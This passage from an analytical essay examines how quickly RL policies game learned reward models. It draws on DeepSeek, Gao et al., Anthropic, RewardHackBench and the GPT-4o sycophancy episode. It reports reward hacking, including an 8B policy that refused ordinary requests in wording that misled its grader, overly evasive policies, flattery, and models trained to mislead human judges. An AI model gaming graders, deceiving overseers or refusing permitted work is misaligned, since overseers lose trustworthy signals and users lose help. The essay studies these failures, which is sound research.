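How quickly a policy games its reward model also depends on how far the policy can move in each round. OpenAI and Meta used PPO's common clipping margin of 0.2, so updates stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the policy generated it. At that rate, a habit such as opening with "Okay" needs about 38 rounds to grow from 0.1% of answers to 90%. DeepSeek set the margin at 10 for R1's first stage, which allows an elevenfold increase, so three rounds would be enough. If the second stage kept this setting, 25 of DeepSeek's rounds could in principle change a token's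 probability as much as about 330 of Meta's.

In practice, the learning rate usually stops the policy from moving that far. With Adam, the optimizer most teams use, one update changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a crude ceiling on how far any weight can travel:

- DeepSeek-R1's preference phase: $400 \times 0.000003 = 0.0012$
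- Llama 2's longest runs: $3{,}200 \times 0.000001 = 0.0032$

By this measure, Meta's policy could move further than DeepSeek's, but less than three times as far, even though it had eight times as many updates. The *AlpacaFarm* run began with a learning rate ten times Meta's, which may partly explain why its performance peaked so early. These comparisons are imprecise because the same change in weights can affect two models very differently.

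KL coefficients don't settle the question either. Meta rescaled its reward scores to a standard spread before applying the penalty, so with a coefficient of 0.01, a drift of 100 nats from the reference model lowers the policy's reward by one standard deviation. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001, but its reward scale was different and its algorithm applies the penalty differently. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps in the first stage. If it did the same in the second stage, counting from the start of that stage, a replacement at step 1,600 would have reset the penalty three-quarters of the way through the preference phase.

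Learned reward models scored only some of the 204,800 answers in that phase. The batches mixed general prompts with reasoning problems checked by programs, and DeepSeek doesn't give the shares. Its datasets contain about 78,000 general prompts and 80,000 reasoning problems. If it drew from them in proportion, the reward models scored about 100,000 answers. The reasoning problems probably also gave some protection against gaming, because a policy that was getting worse at maths or code would have lost reward on them. DeepSeek's 400 steps are therefore not a good guide to how long a run that uses only a reward model can last.

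Apple and ByteDance also mixed rewards. Apple used a reward model for general and image prompts and checked maths answers by rule. ByteDance's run with mixed rewards peaked at around step 3,500. That is almost nine times as many nominal steps as DeepSeek's preference phase, but the difference could come from the rewards, the batches or the size of the updates.

### Whether 10 steps and 400 steps could be the same thing

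Karpathy's estimate that an LLM judge may work for 10 or 20 steps could be close to DeepSeek's 400 or far below it, depending on whether he was counting sampling rounds or updates. His remarks fit either reading. If he was counting rounds like DeepSeek's, 10 to 20 of them would contain 160 to 320 updates and about 82,000 to 164,000 answers, which is close to the length of DeepSeek's preference phase. If he was counting updates on 512 answers each, 20 steps would use only 10,240 answers, a twentieth of DeepSeek's total.

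Two reasonable definitions of failure can also differ by hundreds of steps within a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, puts the split between reward and accuracy at step 1,302. But accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the reward was rising. The reward seems to have been a hand-designed formula, so the case isn't evidence of how quickly learned reward models are gamed.

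The published runs partly support Karpathy's remark. Developers have often kept reinforcement learning against a reward model to a few hundred updates or sampling rounds, and DeepSeek did so because it had seen the policy game the reward. But the runs don't show that a reward model breaks after a fixed number of steps. A team that applied DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps to sampling rounds of 8,192 answers each would train on about 3.3 million answers, sixteen times as many as DeepSeek did.

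## Whether the accounts hold across model sizes, reward models and tasks

Published training runs differ in so many settings at once that they can't show why one reward model lasted longer than another before being gamed. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. In the best-known one, from 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and falls as a policy moves away from its starting point.

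### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human labelers, a design that Wolf and colleagues later adopted. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. For each pair of answers, the researchers labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, without a KL penalty, and used the gold model to score the policy's answers during training.

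The gold score rose and then fell, and a short formula fits the curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The coefficient $a$ sets how quickly drift improves the answers, and $b$ sets how quickly further drift reverses that improvement. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the one that fit best, without deriving it from theory. They note that it probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

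Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, values that make the arithmetic easy and don't come from the paper. The gain is largest where the slope is zero:

$$a - b - b \ln d = 0, \qquad \ln d = \frac{a}{b} - 1 = 1.5$$

That gives $d \approx 4.5$, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and a gain of about 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain falls to zero when $\ln d = a/b = 2.5$, at about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

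For any values of $a$ and $b$, the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. KL grew roughly with the square of the step count in these runs, so the factor in steps is about 2.7. A run that peaks at step 400 would lose all its gain by about step 1,090. Stopping at step 200 would keep 85% of the peak gain, stopping at step 450 would keep over 99%, and stopping at step 800 would keep 61%. This fits Lambert's view of early stopping, at least where quality declines smoothly, and suggests that stopping far too early loses less of the gain than stopping far too late.

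### What changed the curve in 2022

Larger reward models took longer to game. The coefficient $a$ was nearly the same at every size, while $b$ fell steadily as size increased. In the worked case, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106. At the same rate of drift, reaching the later peak takes 2.3 times as many steps, so a peak at step 400 would move to about step 920. A moderate difference between two reward models could therefore explain a good part of the range from "a few hundred" to "a few thousand" steps.

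More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons clearly improved the reward models, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well, whether they reached that error through larger size or more data. Later experiments suggest that this doesn't hold generally. If it did, a team could estimate, before training against a reward model, how long it would last.

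Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. It also drifted slightly less per step, so it did not reach the peak in fewer steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

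Their finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping comes from runs in which the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score, which only levelled off sooner. They caution that the result may depend heavily on other training settings.

The formula also predicts the effect of retraining the reward model, the remedy Schulman describes. If a team divides the total distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gain increases by $b\,d \ln k$, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up. In the worked case, a single run has lost its whole gain at 148 nats, while four rounds covering the same distance would end with a gain of about 6.8, almost four times the peak of a single run. Wolf and colleagues later tried something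 close to this, and policies carried over from round to round did not recover from the early damage, so at least one of the assumptions can fail badly.

This design probably understates how much reward models are gamed, because it measures how far a small reward model departs from a large "gold" one but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues expect it to understate the problem more as the small model approaches the gold model in size.

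*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extends the formula to DPO and similar methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Anthropic's test with two reward models

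*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the test in which Anthropic checked its policies with a second reward model. The test covered a much wider range of sizes than OpenAI's experiment, with seven policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each trained against one its own size. Bai and colleagues conclude that larger reward models are more robust and that every reward model becomes less reliable at higher scores. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

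Some of the fragility at small sizes may come from a mismatch in the data. Nearly all the comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so answers from a much smaller policy were unlike the reward model's training data from the start. Bai and colleagues also call the experiments inconclusive, because the two reward models can share errors. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that larger reward models are more robust, even though they used different measures of quality.

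### KL budgets for three Pythia models

A later comparison suggests that teams can't reuse one model's KL budget for another. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for answers it assigns low probability. The bonus is meant to keep answers varied and needs no reference model.

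With the bonus, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters could drift steadily without collapsing if the learning rate was low. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KL divergences, with all six bonus strengths and even at a learning rate twenty times lower than the one at which it trained well with a KL penalty.

The middle size failed while the smaller and larger sizes did not, so this isn't evidence that larger policies are safer or more dangerous. Each configuration ran only once, and Çağatan and Akgün say they can't fully rule out chance. The result also comes mainly from runs without a reference model. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable, and the largest model needed only a small one.

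This may not conflict with the 2022 finding that policies of two sizes peaked at the same divergence, because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy. Çağatan and Akgün describe the common practice of building the reward model from the policy's own starting model. If they followed it, their reward models changed along with their policies, and either change could explain the difference.

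### Newer experiments with larger graders

The experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic are four years old and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of the OpenAI design with much larger gold models.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of training data, which the 2022 paper had described only loosely. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to a prompt. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

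Growth is slow on the fitted curve, where going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% of what going from 600 to 300,000 added. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because a plain logarithm fits nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. With either form, more comparisons of the same kind soon add little.

Aouad and colleagues also show that, in an idealized case, more drift can't improve quality once the KL divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 300,000 comparisons that limit is about 13 nats, and ten times the data would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats. The 13-nat figure isn't a suitable stopping point for reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than picking the best of several answers does. The study also didn't train any policy.

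In the other study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold grader. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, then used the predicted scores as rewards for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They call the trained graders judges, but these are closer to reward models than to prompted LLM judges because they learned to predict another grader's scores. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, each of which seems to be a sampling round with four updates.

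Every policy trained with a grader that gave a score immediately ended up gaming it, whatever the grader's size. Larger graders generally delayed the decline and led to a higher peak, as in 2022. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the decline.

Other graders reasoned before scoring, but an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against one of them still learned to game it. These graders had looked like a solution at first because the gold grader's scores for the policies kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the 8-billion-parameter policy's outputs, they found it refusing ordinary requests in wording that misled the grader into approving the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they checked. The trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b, which the policy had never trained against, and rewriting the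 gold grader's instructions several times didn't help.

The smaller graders had learned by imitating the gold grader's reasoning, so they probably picked up some of its blind spots. Reasoning graders trained without that reasoning were gamed in the ordinary way, and the gold score revealed it. A rising gold score in such an experiment therefore shows only that two models agree. Gao and colleagues wrote that their systems weren't powerful enough for adversarial behavior, and that such behavior might break the trends they measured. The late jump in the gold score may be such a break.

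The largest policy in any of these controlled tests is Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model from 2022. The newer studies use larger graders, but they train either no policy or one of at most 8 billion parameters. The claim that larger reward models last longer is therefore reasonably well supported, while the claim that policy size makes little difference rests mostly on two small models from 2022.

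### Weaknesses that reward models share

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled RewardHackBench, which tests reward models themselves on 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a good answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model, with flaws of 13 types. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and a language model rewrote each good answer to add a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The remaining pairs come from an existing test of general instructions.

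The researchers tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 of the pairs. The models preferred the good answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Five of the patterns show how much the results varied:

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest of the eight models | Highest | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% | 1 |
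| Drops appropriate caveats | 21.4% | 77.1% | 2 |
| Cites invented cases or statutes | 33.9% | 98.4% | 2 |
| Follows an altered version of the instruction | 43.5% | 95.7% | 2 |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87.1% | 100% | 0 |

All eight models choose correctly less than 80% of the time when the flaw is a missing legal element, and the same is true for missing caveats. Two models prefer the answer with an invented citation more often than not, while the other six choose correctly at least 83% of the time. No model has much difficulty with a reversed burden of proof.

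A second reward model from another developer could therefore help a team catch invented citations, but it would help much less with missing caveats.

Within the InternLM2 family, the average rose from 70.0% at 1.8 billion parameters to 79.9% at 20 billion. But two Skywork models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored higher than the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, and two other models, with 7 and 8 billion, scored barely higher than the smallest InternLM2. How a developer trains a reward model seems to matter at least as much as its size.

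Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these models, so the benchmark can't show how many training steps each would last before being gamed. A reward model may prefer a flawed answer that the policy never writes. Accuracy on fixed answers has also been a poor predictor of gaming in experiments that did train policies. In the study with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter grader scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold grader, where 100 is perfect, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 85.9. Yet the gold score revealed gaming only of the 14-billion-parameter grader. Giving that grader a rubric for each question raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still gamed it.

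### The same maths problems with different rewards

DeepSeek trained on programmed rewards for 10,400 steps and on preference rewards for only 400. That might be because maths is harder to game than conversation, or because a program is harder to game than a learned reward. The two explanations are easy to confuse because maths answers are usually scored by programs and conversations by reward models. Separating them requires training on the same task with each kind of reward.

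Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on a set of maths problems with known answers, and varied how the answers were checked. One run used a program that compares the policy's final answer with the correct one. In others, a small language model gave a second opinion whenever the program rejected an answer, because programs often fail to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. Across several datasets, the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the share was higher for stronger models.

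With the program alone, the reward stayed consistent with GPT-4o's independent grading, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.0% on six maths tests. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no special training as a grader raised that to 57.3%, still without gaming. The researchers then fine-tuned the same small model to check answers. This made it more accurate on fixed examples, but after about 450 iterations the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades fell. The policy had begun answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, much like the "dhdhdhdh" in Karpathy's story. The policy's accuracy eventually collapsed, and even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6%.

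All of these runs used the same task and policy, so the reward must have caused the difference. Ackermann and colleagues' result supports this, since their policy's maths performance collapsed under an LLM judge that was given the correct answers. A learned reward can therefore be gamed even on maths tasks.

But a language model doesn't always fail as a maths grader. Huang and colleagues also trained against a 3-billion-parameter model that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, and the grader's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. The study with gpt-oss-120b offers little support for reasoning graders, even though its results seem to favor them, because the policy had deceived the gold grader as well.

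The untuned model's success may also be partly luck. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave various graders wrong answers designed to fool them. The untuned model accepted an empty symbol 23.6% of the time, not far below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. They attribute the untuned model's success to the 7-billion-parameter policy not being strong enough to find this weakness. If so, a stronger policy might game a grader that a weaker one does not, which would limit the 2022 finding about policy size. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted the empty symbol only 0.4% of the time, but a maths-specialized model of the same size accepted it 18.9% of the time.

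Large graders look promising for checking mathematical answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b reached 95.24% agreement on a test of this task, and suggests that it could supply reliable rewards. A strong model was especially useful for problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. On open-ended requests, however, an 8-billion-parameter policy deceived gpt-oss-120b. Deciding whether two expressions are equal is a much narrower question than deciding whether a reply is good, and probably leaves a policy less room to mislead the grader. The type of task matters indirectly, because it determines which rewards a team can use.

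### Chat, safety and creative writing

Policies game learned rewards sooner on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's 2022 work, a single policy trained on both requests for help and prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Its scores on the harmful prompts rose to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on requests for help stayed well within that range. Bai and colleagues conclude that the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness while it still had room to improve in helpfulness.

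They had seen the consequences earlier in the project, when many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply. These policies might recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and hard to improve on, while being helpful takes a different skill for each request. No training step was the right place to stop, because a run long enough to improve helpfulness would also have made the policy even more evasive.

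The reward models in the RewardHackBench study show a similar imbalance. Liu, Bo and colleagues also ran them on the hardest part of RM-Bench, an older test with separate scores for different subjects. The eight models chose correctly 89% to 98% of the time when the right response was to refuse, and 45% to 86% of the time when it was to answer. Accuracy was 31% to 70% for maths, 25% to 52% for code and 17% to 55% for chat. In chat, seven of the eight chose the worse answer more often than the better one. The pairs of answers are deliberately difficult, so everyday accuracy is higher, but the results suggest that a policy has many more ways to game the reward model in chat than in refusing harmful requests.

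Baldo and colleagues saw quality decline within 200 steps in both story writing and counseling, so their runs don't show that creative writing is the easiest task to game, though one might expect it to be because it has no correct answers to check. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their deceptive 8-billion-parameter policy on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and just behind OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, well below both models.

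That apparent difference between tasks largely disappeared when the researchers changed the reward. They trained another policy from the same starting model, using a grader that compares two answers instead of scoring one. This policy also learned to deceive, by a somewhat different method, and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. On both lists, only o3 ranked higher.

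## How far the testimony can be trusted

Researchers who run controlled experiments publish their settings, so others can check their work. Karpathy, Corbitt and Schulman gave their accounts in a post, a talk and interviews, where nobody expects that much detail. The table compares these accounts with the better-documented ones on five points: whether the speaker saw the run, identifies the system and gives a step count, whether anything besides the reward showed that quality had fallen, and whether the speaker gains from being believed.

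| Account | Saw the run? | System identified? | Steps | Other measure of quality | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, *RLHF is just barely RL* | Doesn't say | No | "Few hundred/thousand" | Visible nonsense | None obvious |
| Karpathy, Dwarkesh Podcast | Says "we" | No | 10 or 20, as a general estimate | Visible nonsense | None obvious |
| Schulman, TalkRL | Worked on such runs | Describes general practice | "A little RL" | None given | His employer relied on RLHF |
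| Lambert | Has trained open models | Describes a general pattern | None | "Downstream evaluations" | Teaches and writes about RLHF |
| Corbitt | Yes | Reward model and its data | About 1,200, later "100" | His own reading | Sells this kind of training |
| DeepSeek | Yes | R1 | 400 | Programming contests | Supports its choice of programmed rewards |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Model sizes | Peak near 3,500 | Test scores, reading outputs | Propose a remedy |
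| Baldo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 200 | Benchmarks graded by language models | Propose a remedy |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Model sizes | Mainly KL divergence | Larger reward model | None obvious |

The most quoted figures, Karpathy's, come from the accounts with the least detail, and the documented runs don't agree on a number either.

Even without a benchmark, Karpathy's story is decent evidence that a policy gamed its judge, because anyone can see that "dhdhdhdh" doesn't solve a maths problem. It is much weaker evidence about timing, because the answers may have stopped improving long before the reward jumped.

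*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, sets a stricter standard for reports of reward hacking. The standard includes stating the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. Corbitt meets the last of these requirements, because training went smoothly after he added a judge that rejected unsupported titles. Karpathy's two accounts meet none of the three.

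### Who worked where

Karpathy helped found OpenAI in 2015. He left to run AI at Tesla, returned in 2023, and left again a year later to start an education company (Fortune, 2026). He was at Tesla for most of the period from 2019 to 2022, when OpenAI published its main RLHF papers. After his return he worked on synthetic data and midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, according to a Chinese news report about a false rumor that he had left Anthropic (杨 [Yang], 2026, *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职*).

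Nothing in his published career shows that he worked on a team that ran RLHF. He may well have watched such runs, since he was at the company that made ChatGPT and knew the people training it, but he could also have been repeating what colleagues told him. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described the InstructGPT paper as a revelation, which suggests that he learned some of this by reading. By then he had been away from OpenAI for more than a year, and he said of the labs, "who knows what they're doing now."

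He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, after making both remarks, so that job gave him no stake in them.

Schulman's knowledge is more clearly first-hand. He worked at OpenAI from 2015 until August 2024, led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, and ran the 2022 gold-model experiments with two other researchers. He then spent about six months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab. Anthropic isn't a fully separate source either, because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, a year before its test with two reward models.

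Lambert's ninth lecture shows how the account passes from one practitioner to another. He calls a peak followed by a decline the "recurring shape" of RLHF runs, and supports this with the curves from Gao and colleagues, Anthropic's test, and OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong with GPT-4o. He takes his list of causes from a 2023 talk by Schulman: the reward model can't fit people's preferences perfectly, it overfits its training data, and the policy optimizes too hard against it.

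Agreement among Karpathy, Schulman, Lambert, and Gao and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers. Suppose one account triples the odds that a claim is true. A second, independent account of the same quality would triple them again, for a ninefold increase, but one that only repeats the first would not change them.

DeepSeek, ByteDance, Sword Health and Corbitt add more evidence, because each saw gaming in their own runs. They probably knew the OpenAI results and what to look for, which could have influenced how they interpreted a falling test score. That knowledge can't explain why Corbitt's policy gave every story the same headline. Several independent sources report that policies game learned rewards, but far fewer report that they do so after a few hundred steps.

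People also state findings more confidently as they repeat them. Gao and colleagues tested two policy sizes and chose their formula because it fit the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee". It also calls the pattern remarkably consistent across model sizes, but Çağatan and Akgün found that a mid-sized model failed where a smaller and a larger one did not.

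*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) seems to reverse the result of the same experiment. It says that a 2023 paper, apparently the conference version of Gao and colleagues' work, showed that overoptimization gets worse with larger reward models and more training data. Gao and colleagues found that both helped.

### Which failures get told

A policy that collapses into nonsense makes a better story than a run that goes as planned. Suppose 5 of 100 runs collapse, and people talk about all 5 but only one in 50 of the other 95. A listener would hear about five collapses and about two uneventful runs, and might conclude that around 70% of runs collapse.

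The stories also overrepresent gibberish such as "the the the" and "dhdhdhdh". *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews earlier research and concludes that reward hacking mostly exploits superficial features of ordinary language that correlate with high scores. More typical but less interesting to retell are the longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' runs and the replies beginning with "Okay" at Sword Health.

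This bias can also hide gaming. A team may never notice that its policy has learned to pad its answers, and a company has little reason to publish a failure it caught before release. Sudden collapses are therefore probably less common than anecdotes suggest, while subtle gaming may be more common.

Research papers also have a selection problem. Researchers proposing a remedy need a baseline that fails, so they have a reason to choose settings in which gaming appears quickly. Wolf and colleagues used very small reward models and a KL penalty that hardly restrained the policy. Ackermann and colleagues' policy collapsed on school maths problems when they trained it against an LLM judge with no KL penalty, but improved with an ordinary one. These baselines show that gaming can happen under the chosen settings, but they don't show how common it is in the runs that developers use for products.

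DeepSeek has a different interest in reporting that learned rewards fail, because such failures make its choice of programmed rewards for reasoning tasks look better. But it also admitted a weakness in its method, that it had no good way to scale up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward. And it stopped after 400 steps with preference rewards, giving up whatever a longer phase might have gained, so it presumably believed its own explanation.

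Programmed rewards also have faults, which DeepSeek had less reason to stress. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, trained only on programmed rewards, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models, which seems right.

### When the fault is in the code

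A score that rises while quality falls can also be the result of faulty code. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, which was either a response to a question about a long story from the QuALITY test or a program for a coding problem from the APPS set. The paper attracted attention because Wen and colleagues said they had used a standard RLHF pipeline, so it looked as if ordinary training would produce the effect.

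Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, meant to build on this work. They first reran the QuALITY experiment with the original code and got similar curves, with reward rising and accuracy slipping. But each of their trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The released model from before reinforcement learning already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published by the machine learning conference ICLR, traces this to missing text. The code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story. In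 most cases, the policy couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

To correct this, they gave both models the whole story, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. In the corrected run, the policy trained against a learned reward for 536 steps without visible gaming, though the run used 30,000 answers, fewer than most of the developers' runs.

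In a further test, the researchers left the missing text out again but kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They still write that the gaming was "entirely due to" the missing text, which is too strong, because the change of model or instructions may have been enough to remove it. The original decline in accuracy was also only about two points, near the 50% expected from guessing, so there was little gaming to reproduce.

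The re-examination covers only part of the original paper. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges or test the second reward model, which Wen and colleagues had trained specifically for QuALITY. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, although they found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That experiment wouldn't count as a case of gaming a reward model anyway, because its reward came from running two easy tests on each program.

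The original team replied that the reward models' flaws were deliberate. They withheld the story to imitate raters who don't have time to read a long document. They pointed out that popular training software also shortens texts, and that companies smaller than the leading labs may not be able to afford training on long ones. They hadn't prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and they still consider the deception unintended, though they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

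This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a study of poor supervision, but it doesn't justify calling the pipeline standard, especially since the paper never mentioned that the models lacked the text. Chandna and colleagues dispute that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback can have that effect.

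Fluri may have an interest too, having coauthored *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of misalignment need stronger evidence. But the code is public, so readers can check Fluri's criticism.

People still cite the original result from Wen and colleagues, sometimes inaccurately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists it as evidence that policies produce high-scoring answers that people consider poor. Wen and colleagues reported nearly the reverse, that people were more easily convinced by wrong answers.

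Before blaming the reward model, a team should check whether the policy could have earned a high score by answering correctly. If the policy can't see the information it needs to do so, the number of steps before it starts gaming the reward model is weak evidence of how quickly gaming begins in ordinary use. Nobody can make this check for the run in Karpathy's podcast story, because he doesn't identify it.

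### What official accounts leave out

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, and that their weights shape the model's behavior. It believes that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check.

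The account leaves out what the primary signal consists of and how much weight each signal had. It also includes no step count, KL divergence or stopping rule, so readers can't tell from it whether a shorter run would have avoided the problem.

The explanation doesn't depend on a long run. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the flattering answer wins when

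$$0.7 + w > 1, \qquad w > 0.3.$$

Above that weight, training favors flattery from the first step. Stopping early would limit how far the policy moves toward flattery, but reversing the direction would require changing the weights or the signals.

OpenAI was also less certain about the cause than some retellings suggest. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed. Lambert blames the thumbs signal more firmly than OpenAI did. He may be right, but he labels part of his explanation as intuition.

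OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. It said OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the later account describes a reward signal based on those ratings as new in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but neither account explains this.

OpenAI says it uses system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside major models, to describe its safety testing for big launches. Tests of a finished model can show that it flatters users or exploits graders, but not when it learned to do so or how the reward model's score changed at the time. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also promised to list known limitations when it announces smaller updates, but these too describe the finished model.

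Research papers can provide the missing record. In 2026, Baldo and colleagues published the reward model's scores alongside separate measures of quality throughout training. Meta's trials of its chat models, which Nie and colleagues describe, compared only finished versions, so they can't show when gaming began within a run.
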